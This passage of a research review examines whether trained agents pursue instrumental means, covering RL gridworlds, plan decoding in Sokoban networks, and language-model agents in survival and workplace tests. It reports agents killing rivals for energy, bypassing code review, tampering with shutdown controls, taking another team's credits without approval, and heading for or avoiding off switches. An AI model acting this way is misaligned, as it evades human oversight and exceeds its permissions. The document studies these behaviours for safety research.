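Brown and Young explain these effects with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the value of the current goal to a fixed target and then stops. Suppose, as a simplification, that the target is 4 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. If the next goal is a red ring, it already has a value of 2 because it is red. Training adds the missing 2, split equally between red and ring, so red rises to 3 and ring to 1, while cross stays at 2. A red cross is now worth 5 and a red ring 4, so the agent would prefer its old goal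 to its current one.

The old preference survives in this example because no red cross appears in the second stage, so the agent loses nothing by favouring it. The same is true of the agents that collected shields and surplus keys. However, Brown and Young rewarded the first goal directly, so their results concern former ends, not former means. They used one network design and one training run per sequence. A version of their model that ignored the order of the stages predicted choices almost as well, so order probably explains only a small part of the agents' preferences.

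Krakovna and Kramar's theorem about shutdown assumes that every goal compatible with training is equally likely. These agents' choices were too consistent to have come from a random draw among such goals. Their goals in new situations depended on what they had trained on and on which features their networks picked up most easily.

### When the reward pays for the means

In the cases so far, agents pursued a useless means even though the reward function was correct. Designers can cause similar behaviour by rewarding the means itself, as Sutton and Barto warned. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even a small reward for the means can lead to the worst possible result.

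They describe a faulty reward function r̂ as a mixture of the true reward r and the value V*, the measure of how much reward a state leads to under the best policy:

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV*

Here β, which is greater than 0 and at most 1, is the degree of confusion between ends and means. Rescaling r̂ or adding a constant to it doesn't change which policy is best.

The example has three states: a common state with a reward of 0, a means with a reward of −1, and an end with a large reward. The agent has to pass through the means to reach the end, after which it returns to the common state and usually waits there for a long time. It can also stay at the means indefinitely.

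Suppose the end has a reward of 200, the means has a true reward of −1, and a full cycle takes 100 steps on average, including one step at each. Going round the cycle earns (200 − 1)/100 = 1.99 per step. If the designers mistakenly give the means a reward of 3, the cycle appears to earn (200 + 3)/100 = 2.03 per step, while staying at the means appears to earn 3. The agent therefore stays at the means and never reaches the end. Its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible, because the designers added 4 to the reward for the means, which is only 2 per cent of the reward for the end.

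Marklund and colleagues identify two features of an environment that make this possible. The agent can't often return to high-reward states, and it can easily stay at or return to a state that leads to high reward but gives little itself. Keys and Chests mostly lacks the second feature. A small reward for each key would encourage detours, but the keys in a maze run out, and the agent would then have reason to open the remaining chests.

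Marklund and colleagues recount an experiment in which Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play Montezuma's Revenge with a reward function learned from human feedback. The agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key, and the learned function gave high reward for climbing it. The agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely instead of finishing the level.

Such errors can arise because people judge an action by where it leads. If someone prefers a clip of an agent climbing towards a key, a learning method may treat the climb itself as what the person wants. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way, a common method given unlimited comparisons between single steps learns the value function instead of the reward.

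They also apply the argument to self-preservation, though nobody trained an agent to test this case. Suppose people want an agent to shut down, but a faulty reward function also rewards it for steps towards shutting down. The agent may then stay on so that it can keep earning reward for almost shutting down. In Omohundro's argument, by contrast, an agent stays on because this helps it reach some other goal.

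An agent that stays on the top rung and an agent that collects useless keys behave similarly, but they need different remedies. The ladder agent is doing what its reward function rewards, so more varied training would not make it leave. The key collector is losing reward, and training on mazes with surplus keys can correct its behavior.

### A drive or a habit?

The agents trained on 25-step runs have a drive to collect shields, in the everyday sense that they learned to pursue shields and keep doing so after shields stop being useful. They can detect that the monsters have gone, they lose reward by collecting shields, and they are otherwise competent. The agent that followed the misleading bot is similarly persistent and loses much more reward. The evidence is weaker for the key collectors, because many of their detours make little difference to the return.

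Rewarding outcomes was not enough by itself to produce this persistence. All the agents in the shield experiment had the same reward, world and algorithm. Those with longer training runs also learned to collect shields, but they stopped once the monsters were gone, most likely because their training had included times when shields were useless.

It is therefore fair to call the behaviour a habit produced by narrow training, though an unusual one. Adams's rats kept pressing a lever they had pressed hundreds of times, whereas the key collectors find their way to keys in mazes they have never seen, even when they don't need more keys. They also try to reach the keys in the inventory display, which suggests that they respond partly to what a key looks like and not only to what it would let them do.

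Failures outside these specially designed worlds also fit this reading. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports that agents trained on Atari games systematically failed when researchers simplified the games, whichever algorithm had trained them. A language model, which is trained very differently, also picked up a useless key in 17 per cent of its runs in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026).

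Each agent kept pursuing the particular thing that had been useful in training. None of these experiments shows a general drive to accumulate, because nobody tested whether the key collectors would hoard anything else or whether the shield collectors would gather a new form of protection.

Variety is a dependable remedy only if designers know what to vary. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay fixed during training, and designers can't anticipate every one that will later change. ACCEL finds revealing mazes automatically, but in the main experiments its edits could not create such mazes, so the training mixture had to include at least a few already.

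Continued learning can also correct an agent, though it may take a long time. In another of Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each tree it chops down and never stops learning. Trees grow back faster when more are standing. The chance of a new tree at each step is about 29 per cent with nine trees, 9 per cent with one, and one in a million with none. Early on, chopping faster always earned more, and the agent became good enough to clear nearly all the trees. It then went a long time with almost no reward before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the chance of regrowth on bare ground to zero, the agent still cut down the last tree, and it never got another reward to learn from.

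## What the agents' networks show about planning

An agent that collects keys it cannot use has probably not worked out what keys are for. Even an agent that stops collecting them may not have worked this out, because it could have learned one habit for mazes with spare chests and another for mazes without. For example, the agents that gathered shields only while monsters were present could have learned to do so without predicting anything.

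The difference matters most when the goal changes. Suppose the corridor with the key also contains a ladder that has never been useful, and the designers now reward the agent for reaching a high window. An agent that knows what ladders do and can predict where its actions lead can fetch the ladder on its first attempt, whereas one that relies on habits will ignore it until further training rewards using it. If an agent has learned a means only as a habit, Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments give no reason to expect it to use the same means for another goal.

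Behaviour alone rarely settles which kind of agent it is, so some researchers have looked for plans in the agents' networks.

### Decoding a forager's route

ForageWorld, the survival game in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, takes place on a 96 × 96 grid, of which the agent sees only the 9 × 11 cells around it. The agent eats cows, drinks from lakes and has to sleep, while predators chase it on sight. Cows become scarce where it has fed. Each run has a new map and can last up to 100,000 steps. The agent gets a reward of 0.5 per step when health, food, drink and energy are all above half, and 0.2 less for each one that is below. This formula is more lenient than the paper's summary of it. The agent gets no reward for exploring, remembering where food was or going back there.

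The researchers trained the agents with PPO and gave them a recurrent layer of 512 units, which acts as a memory by carrying information from one step to the next. In a new arena, the agents first walked in widening loops from their starting point, then moved more directly between places where they had found food. Agents without a memory got stuck in small loops and died early.

To find out what guided the agents, the researchers fitted a statistical model to 7,978 decisions about which food patch to revisit. Agents favoured patches that they had visited recently or where they had seen more cows, and slightly avoided those where they had met predators. These factors explained only a modest part of the choices. The model did not include distance, so agents may have favoured recently visited patches simply because they were close. In a 2026 account of *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*,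 the researchers acknowledge that an agent walking towards food could be planning a route, deciding from moment to moment or following a simple rule.

They therefore tried to decode the agent's future position from its memory. They recorded the activity of the 512 units at each step and fitted a linear formula to predict where the agent would be a given number of steps later, relative to its starting point. They fitted the formula on the first three quarters of each episode and tested it on the rest. For predictions up to 50 to 100 steps ahead, the formula beat a baseline built from the agents' average movement, and its accuracy improved as the agents trained. The effect persisted when they varied the number of arenas.

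The researchers call this a strong indicator of planning, but one of their controls weakens the case. They had also trained these agents to report their current position relative to the start, a task separate from the reward. In agents trained without this task, decoding fell to chance. Those agents did worse in large arenas, but their movement patterns changed little. Training on the reward alone therefore did not produce the decodable positions, and much of the foraging did not depend on them.

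An agent's present position also helps to predict its future one. An agent near the edge of the arena will often be closer to the centre later, because it can't go any further out and these agents tend to return to their starting point. A decoder could use this pattern to predict future positions even if the network contained no plan. A stricter baseline would be a decoder given the agent's true position and recent path. Researchers could then check whether adding the network's memory improves the predictions.

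The same difficulty affects an earlier study of OpenAI Five, a system that played the world champions of the team game Dota 2 in 2019. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained small networks to predict from the system's memory which buildings its team would attack, and found evidence of these objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead. They did not compare these predictions with predictions from the visible game state, or alter the memory to see whether the team's target changed. Destroying towers also earned reward directly, so it is not a clear case of an instrumental subgoal.

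### Finding and editing plans in Sokoban

The best evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. An agent typically gets −0.1 per step, 1 for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing. It often has to give up a little reward now, by walking round a box or pushing it the long way, to get much more later.

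The agents in these studies use a network called DRC, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers, and the network updates it three times before every move. The network has no built-in game model or search procedure.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They looked for such sequences with linear probes, which are classifiers that compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the agent's memory. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction, and another predicted whether the agent would step onto it and from which side.

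Both probes did far better than probes given the board instead of the memory. The network had therefore already computed something about its future moves that a simple classifier could not extract from the board.

To test whether the agent used this information, Bush and colleagues edited the memory. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. A probe has a set of weights, w, for each answer it can give. The researchers added the weights for "never" to the memory of squares on the short route, and the weights for the desired direction to the first square of the long one:

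g′ = g + w

Here g is the memory of a square before the edit and g′ is the memory after it. Depending on the layer the researchers edited, the agent walked the long way in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, compared with 28 to 34 per cent when they used random weights of similar size. Edits to the route of a box worked in 56 to 81 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 per cent with random weights. The researchers marked a direction only at the start of the long route, so the network had to supply the rest.

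These levels were simple. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used standard difficult levels and a more precise editing method. They scored the probes' predictions by F1, which penalizes both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 100.

| What the probe predicts | F1 | Edits that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
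| Direction in which a box will leave a square | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction in which the agent will leave a square | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

A probe can predict well even when editing the activations it reads hardly affects what the agent does. The probe for the next box is much better than chance, but these edits change the agent's action only about one time in 18. By contrast, edits based on the box-direction probe often worked. That probe predicted over 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps in advance.

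The agent tended not to follow edits that would have made the puzzle unsolvable, such as pushing a box against a wall when the box had to come away again later. The probe's success rate rises to 82.5 per cent if an edit counts as successful when any of the three other directions works. When the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually went back to a better route, which an agent replaying a memorized sequence of moves would not do.

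Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later found the plan without probes. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, they inspected the network's 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square, and identified 59 that represent future paths. A channel for "right", for example, is active on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. Erasing what the 59 path channels had carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference.

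The network's weights also show how it builds a path. The network marks a few squares next to each box and each target, then extends the marks step by step, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Where a path runs into a wall, a negative value spreads back along it and erases it. If two paths for a box compete, the stronger suppresses the other. The weights that extend a path match the change in position each move causes, so the network has learned part of a model of the game from reward alone.

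Showing that a plan affects behaviour seems to be harder than decoding it, even when AI agents do the research. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and Bush and colleagues' research question, but not the results. The group recovered 76 per cent of the findings on average. It did better with probes than with interventions, and did not discover that the network plans from both ends. This is a partial replication at best, because the agents' language models may have learned about the original paper in training.

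### Time to think

If the network improves its plan with each update, extra updates should help. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, which gave it 15 more updates. The plan their probes decoded became steadily more accurate. During the first 50 million steps of training, extra time began to help the agent solve more levels at about the point when its plans became decodable.

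In Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 experiments, giving the agent six extra steps of thinking time raised its success rate by 4.7 per cent. The agent solved some levels only with this extra time. Without it, the agent pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which earned an easy reward but blocked the rest of the puzzle.

The agent also learned to give itself more time. It sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, mostly within the first five steps of a level. A four-step circle loses 0.4 points, and finishing the level earns 10. Ignoring discounting and the rewards for single boxes, the circle is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by more than 4 percentage points.

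Taufeeque and colleagues found that the decoded plan was worse than usual when the agent began a circle and improved 60 per cent faster while it circled. Making the agent wait six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. When they trained new agents with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, these agents stood still in place of many of their circles.

Pacing is therefore one of the clearest instrumental subgoals in any of these experiments. It loses reward, it doesn't move the boxes, and the agent mostly stops doing it when given time to plan in another way. It also resembles, on a very small scale, the cognitive enhancement on Bostrom's list. But pacing may be a habit. The network could have learned to walk in circles whenever its plan is incomplete, without predicting that the plan will improve.

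### A planner with one goal

The Sokoban network represents where its pushes lead, but it may not represent what they are worth. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each plan and did not find one. In 2025, they likened the strength of a path in the network to a value estimate, because targets strengthen it and obstacles weaken it. But longer paths are not weaker, even though the agent loses 0.1 points with every step. The agent usually takes the shorter path because its two ends meet sooner in the network, and the researchers were able to use this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The critic's value estimates don't show whether the network chooses plans by their worth, because they need not match what the actor does, as with the CoinRun agents.

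Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. Their evidence supports this for the goal of getting boxes onto targets. Planning toward that goal is flexible. Bush and colleagues saw plans adapt when walls appeared or disappeared. Strengthening the weights that extend paths also allowed a network trained on small boards to solve a level of 40 × 40 squares.

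These tests all kept the same goal. The network starts its paths at boxes and targets because its weights respond to them, so it might be unable to plan how to keep a box off a target or reach an empty square. The ability that matters for instrumental convergence is finding the same means for a new goal, and a planner can lack it while still finding new ways to reach its old goal. One could test for this ability by giving the trained network a new goal and measuring how much further training it needs, compared with a network that has memorized a few Sokoban levels.

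The network's design probably helped too. Its memory matches the board square by square and updates several times per move, which suits a method that extends paths one square at a time. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a network without recurrent memory and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

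### What an agent with many goals must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask what an agent must have learned if it can achieve many different goals. Their agent receives a goal along with its observations. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability, where δ is its failure rate.

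They prove that anyone who can query this agent's policy can work out how the world responds to its actions. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the error of the estimate is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

When an action works half the time and the agent always does as well as the best policy, the error is at most 0.1 for n = 51 and at most 0.05 for n = 201. If the agent instead has a failure rate of one half, n must be 101 to guarantee an error of at most 0.1.

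The proof uses goals that offer a choice. Suppose a lever sometimes opens a gate. We ask the agent to pull the lever 100 times and make the gate open either at most 30 times or more than 30 times, and to show by its first action which it is attempting. If it picks "more than 30", the lever probably works more than about 30 per cent of the time. We can then repeat the question with other numbers to find where the agent's choice changes, which gives an estimate of the probability that the lever opens the gate.

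The theorem does not apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of an action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can act optimally without its policy revealing anything about these probabilities.

The other conditions exclude most of the agents in game and gridworld experiments. The theorem requires a world with a finite number of states that the agent observes fully, whereas a ForageWorld agent sees only its surroundings. The agent must also be able to reach every state from every other. An off switch that ends the run violates this condition, and so does a Sokoban box stuck in a corner. Most importantly, the hiders, key collectors and button pressers learned from one reward and took no goal as input, so they never showed the competence that the theorem assumes.

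Even where it applies, the theorem shows only that the policy contains the information. Richens and colleagues state that it does not show that the agent uses a world model to plan. A table listing the best action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem, but looking up an action in it would involve no prediction. The theorem does imply that an agent that handles many long goals well has learned enough about its world for a person or a further training process to work out which steps would help achieve a new goal.

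### Hide-and-seek agents

No published study appears to have looked for plans in the networks of the hiders that lock ramps. The closest is *Visual Hide and Seek* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2019), which used a simpler game with one hider and one seeker. The hider saw only camera images and earned a small reward for each step before capture. A probe of its network predicted with 75 per cent accuracy whether the seeker could see the hider, compared with 64 per cent for an untrained network. When the seekers searched at random and the maps varied, the figures were 95 and 71 per cent. The probe decoded only whether the hider was currently visible, and the researchers did not look for future actions or edit the decoded information in the network.

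The agents in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* had trouble using their shelter-building skills on a new task, which suggests habits more than plans. The Sokoban methods would give more direct evidence. Researchers could train a probe on a hider's network to predict, early in the preparation phase, which ramp the hider will lock and where the team will shelter, and compare it with a probe trained only on the hider's observations. They could then edit the network so that it represents a ramp as already locked. A hider that plans should skip that ramp and still finish the shelter. If the edit instead disrupted the whole routine, locking the ramp would look more like one step in a learned sequence.

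## Language-model agents in gridworlds and survival simulations

OpenAI's hiders began with random policies, so whatever they learned about ramps came from playing the game. A language model goes through several stages of training before it plays. In the first, called pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, including game guides, survival stories and fiction about computers that refuse to be switched off. Developers then train it further on example answers, on people's preferences between answers and often with RL on tasks such as mathematics. If the finished model attacks a rival for food, outcome training may not have contributed to that behavior.

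Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested how pretraining data affects a model's choices by pretraining several models from scratch. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most documents about AI removed. The researchers then described situations to each model and offered it two actions, one of which went against its developers' wishes but would help with many goals, for example by keeping the model running or gaining it resources. The first model chose this action 45 per cent of the time and the second 31 per cent. A third model, whose data included extra documents about AI systems behaving well, chose it 9 per cent of the time. None of these models had yet received any reward, so pretraining data alone can change how often a model chooses a convergent means, at least in multiple-choice questions.

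### Killing for energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models in a world based on Sugarscape, a simulation from the 1990s in which simple agents compete for food. The agents live on a 30 × 30 grid and die when their energy runs out. Moving uses 2 units of energy, standing still uses 1, and finding an energy source gives 50. An agent with enough energy can use 150 units to produce offspring. Agents can also give energy to others, or kill them and take their energy. The researchers told the agents the rules but gave them no goal and no reward.

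When energy was plentiful, agents run by GPT-4o-mini reproduced, and their numbers grew exponentially. In a larger simulation that allowed sharing and killing, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally, while GPT-4.1-mini agents reproduced often and shared little.

To test extreme scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. They ran the test with the usual instructions and again with one added sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. The table gives the percentage of trials in which agents attacked or shared.

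| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked, told it was a game | Shared, told it was a game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0 | 83 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |

These percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and one of six with it. If the sentence had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur about 8 per cent of the time.

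GPT-4o attacked less when an extra sentence called the simulation a "game", although the sentence changed none of the rules. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that it attacked less because its earlier aggression reflected a genuine survival instinct. But an agent that killed because it needed energy would have needed it just as much in a game. The drop is easier to explain if the model was responding to the kind of story it seemed to be in.

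The instructions may have encouraged the killing, since they told agents that they could kill others to get their energy and asked each agent to describe its thoughts and feelings before acting. In preliminary tests, milder words for killing led to similar behaviour, so the choice of word probably mattered little, but the instructions still presented energy as a reason to kill. The attacker gained very little, since 20 units of energy last for at most 20 more steps of standing still.

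In another test, the researchers did give agents a task, to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. When the way was safe, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude-3.5-Haiku complied in every trial. When they had to cross poison they had been told was deadly, they complied in a third of trials. GPT-4.1, Claude-Sonnet-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro complied every time in both conditions.

The agents' only task was to fetch the treasure, and those that turned back to avoid the poison failed at it. They survived by abandoning their goal, as a person or a character in a story might, whereas Omohundro's chess robot protects itself in order to achieve its goal.

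Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to pretraining, arguing that people write about decisions, resources and one another in ways that reflect survival, and that models absorb these patterns. The study didn't compare models trained on different text, so it can't confirm this. If they are right, the attacks look like those of the apple-gathering agents but have a different cause. The apple-gathering agents learned over millions of steps that removing a rival left more apples, whereas the language models attacked without any training in the simulation.

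### Off switches and unfamiliar symbols

Two groups have put language models in the off-switch gridworld, where a tile on the direct route may freeze the agent and a button on a longer route disables the tile. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave each model the grid as text and told it little except that it was the letter A and could move in four directions. They withheld the rules partly because the models' training data may include descriptions of these gridworlds, which have been public since 2017.

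Qwen3-235B-Thinking, one of the four models tested, mistook the interruption tile, marked I, for an item to collect. Its written reasoning shows that it walked into the tile and, when it froze, concluded that it must have picked the item up. The model looked safe from its score because it averaged 41.3 points over the runs in which nothing froze it, close to the 42 for walking straight to the goal.

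None of the four models used the button reliably. Çağatan and Zhao stopped each run after 50 steps, so the direct route was worth (42 − 50)/2 = −4 on average and the route past the button was worth 38. Every model averaged less than zero over all runs. These results are weak evidence about whether the models would disable an off switch on purpose, because the models had no way of knowing that the world contained one.

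Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, explained each world's rules to the model without mentioning safety. The model was told to reach the target efficiently and had to plan its whole route in advance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the 12-step route past the button, but Gemini 3 Flash rarely did.

| Agent | Preparation | Behaviour in the off-switch world |
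|---|---|---|
| A2C | A million steps of RL in this world | Pressed the button |
| Rainbow | A million steps of RL in this world | Ignored the interruptions |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | No training here, no rules given | Walked onto the tile, taking it for an item |
| GPT-5-mini | No training here, no rules given | Usually failed to reach the goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No training here, mechanics explained | Took the route past the button |
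| Gemini 3 Flash | No training here, mechanics explained | Rarely pressed the button |

Claude's detour fits Omohundro's argument better than A2C's does. A2C had to be frozen many times before it learned to go to the button, but Claude had no practice and may have worked out from a description that the detour was worthwhile. It may instead have recognized a well-known test, or learned from its training text that buttons are meant to be pressed. Gallego acknowledges that the study does not separate what the models learned in pretraining from what they learned in the experiment.

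Gallego then added a warning whenever the agent stepped on the button, and let the model write rules for its next attempts. Claude switched to the direct route. Its new rules described the button as a hazard and the interruption tile as safe, so it had learned to avoid the button but not that people should be able to stop it.

In a version set in a software company, the agent had to release some code. It could submit the code to a review, which stopped the release half the time, or bypass the review. Without warnings or a chance to reflect on earlier attempts, Claude and Gemini both bypassed the review in every run. When they could reflect on their rewards alone, still without warnings, Claude stopped bypassing the review, while Gemini mostly continued to do so.

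Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller language models with RL, in four gridworlds other than the off-switch one. In one of these, the agent has to cross an island to a goal without stepping into the water. Models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) all did badly before this training, and most of them headed for the water after it.

Stepping into the water ended the run, and every step before that lost the agent a point. A model that wandered without finding the goal therefore scored worse than one that drowned quickly. Çağatan and Zhao think the models mistook water for the goal, since both end the run, and that training reinforced the mistake. The largest model learned to reach the goal properly in only one of its training runs. The penalty for each step had the same effect as in the maze with the off switch. Training on outcomes pushed these language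 models away from survival, which is hard to attribute to survival stories in their training data.

### The useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in a world much like the corridor with the key. The model saw the entire grid as text and chose one move at a time. In all 100 runs where a locked door blocked the way to the goal, it fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal.

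When the researchers then removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. It made few mistakes, but 75 per cent of its wasted moves took it closer to the key. In a third set of grids, two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs, whereas an agent that was indifferent to the key and always reached the goal would have picked it up in about half. The model reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs, compared with 76 per cent in the same grids without a key.

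The researchers conjecture that the model's task competes with associations from its training, such as the link between keys and progress in games. This is plausible, but the instructions also explained what keys and doors do, and mentioning a key may be enough to draw a model towards it. Replacing the key with an unfamiliar object that does the same job would help distinguish these explanations, because the attraction should weaken if it came from training on text about games.

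Unlike the RL agents in Keys and Chests, GPT-OSS-20B usually did not pick up the key once the door was removed. The training mazes explain the RL agents' habit of collecting keys, but no one can identify which part of GPT-OSS-20B's training led it to pick up the key in the other runs.

### Whether RL makes instrumental answers more common

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares language models trained directly with RL to models tuned on human feedback, using a test called InstrumentalEval. The test has 76 written scenarios in six categories, including avoiding shutdown, making copies of oneself and deceiving people. Another language model judges whether each answer contains instrumental reasoning.

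A difference between two such groups of models is hard to attribute to RL because the models also differ in size, training data and safety training. Tuning on human feedback usually involves RL too, so the comparison is between two sources of reward rather than between RL and no RL. Some of the scenarios also steer the model toward the behaviour being tested. In one, an AI organizing a climate conference must describe how it plans to handle influential sceptics, including any steps people might not notice.

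*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) made a cleaner comparison by following one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training, using checkpoints its developers had released from different stages. In the last stage, RL rewarded answers that a program could check, for example in mathematics and coding.

| Stage of training | Answers judged instrumental |
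|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 25.0% |
| After training on preferred answers | 38.2% |
| RL, step 200 | 46.1% |
| RL, step 800 | 22.4% |
| End of RL | 11.8% |

The rate rose before RL began, peaked early in RL and then fell to less than half its starting level. In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5 per cent before these two stages to 22.4 per cent after them. RL on checkable answers did not make this family steadily more inclined to instrumental reasoning. Instrumental convergence does not clearly predict such an increase, because owning more computers or avoiding shutdown does not make a short proof correct. Alparslan and colleagues make a similar point about the narrowness of the reward.

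The exact rates are uncertain because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of answers at the peak, compared with 88 per cent at the end. The researchers also limited each response to 1,024 tokens (word fragments), which a reasoning model can use up before it answers. If the model reasoned longer late in training, unfinished answers could explain some of the decline.

Changing the instructions has a larger effect than any of these stages. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, added a short instruction to each of the same 76 scenarios. The judge labelled 81.7 per cent of answers from Qwen3-30B Instruct as instrumental when the instruction encouraged the model to preserve its ability to act, and 2.8 per cent when it demanded openness and obedience to human overrides.

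Hoscilowicz also tested the version of this model that had only been pretrained. It gave instrumental answers 60 per cent of the time with the encouraging addition and 25 per cent with the discouraging one. A language model can therefore produce such answers before any training with rewards, and the later training of the Instruct version made them easier to suppress. Tests of whether language models resist shutdown are similarly sensitive to wording.

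### Shortcuts at work

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko studied what models do when they have real tools and no leading questions. They set up seven office-like tasks on simulated computers, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that broke the rules. In one task, the agent has to keep cloud services running despite a budget shortfall and can take credits from another team without approval. In another, the agent's machine is set to shut down before it finishes an analysis, and the agent can tamper with the shutdown controls. Not all the shortcuts are convergent means in Bostrom's sense, but several involve gaining resources or staying in operation.

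Ten models did each task in eight variants, three times each. They took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. These rates are more trustworthy than those from InstrumentalEval because the researchers scored what happened on the computer rather than what the models wrote about it.

The variants come close to the tests this subject needs. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, so that only the shortcut could complete the task, use of the shortcut rose by 15.7 percentage points. Emphasizing that the task was critical had no comparable effect. In two other variants, the rules permitted the shortcut, but it helped with the task in only one. Models used it 7.6 percentage points less often when it didn't help. They mostly treated the shortcut as a means of completing the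 task, and many stopped using it when it no longer served that purpose.

In most runs with a blocked procedure, the models did not take the shortcut, so they often accepted failure. When the budget task could not be completed by official means, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and stopped. GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and said the finance department would sort it out later. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models on three tasks, a reminder to report obstacles reduced the number of runs with shortcuts from 13 of 18 to 4.

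This is good evidence of conditional instrumental behaviour in language models, but it doesn't show where the behaviour came from, because all ten models had been through pretraining and further training before the experiment.

### Separating pretraining from outcome training

An experiment that separates the effects of pretraining text and outcome training would have to vary both. Researchers could pretrain one model on ordinary text and another on text without stories about AI, survival or games, then divide copies of each into three groups. The first group would get no outcome training. The second would train in a world where a certain object prevents the agent from being frozen, and the third in a world where the same object does nothing. In both worlds, the reward would depend only on reaching the goal.

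The object should have an arbitrary name, and the instructions should not explain what the object does. Otherwise a model could work out its use from the description, as Claude may have done with the button. Researchers would save copies throughout training, as OLMo's developers did, then test all the models in new worlds where the object only sometimes helps.

| Possible result | Best explanation |
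|---|---|
| Only the model with ordinary reading seeks the object, even without outcome training | Pretraining |
| Both models learn to seek it, but only where it prevents freezing | Outcome training |
| Both learn to seek it where it helps, but the model with ordinary reading learns much faster | Pretraining helps the model discover a means that outcome training then reinforces |

Much of this can be done with existing methods. Tice and colleagues have pretrained models with and without text about AI, using about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip for each model. The comparison proposed here would need a broader filter, since theirs left in stories of human survival. Çağatan and Zhao have a working method for training language models in gridworlds. The first step requiring the least compute would be to apply that method in the off-switch world, with the tile and button renamed, and compare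 each model before and after training. This would show whether outcome training can teach a language model to disable an off switch, but only the pretraining comparison could show how much the pretraining text contributed.
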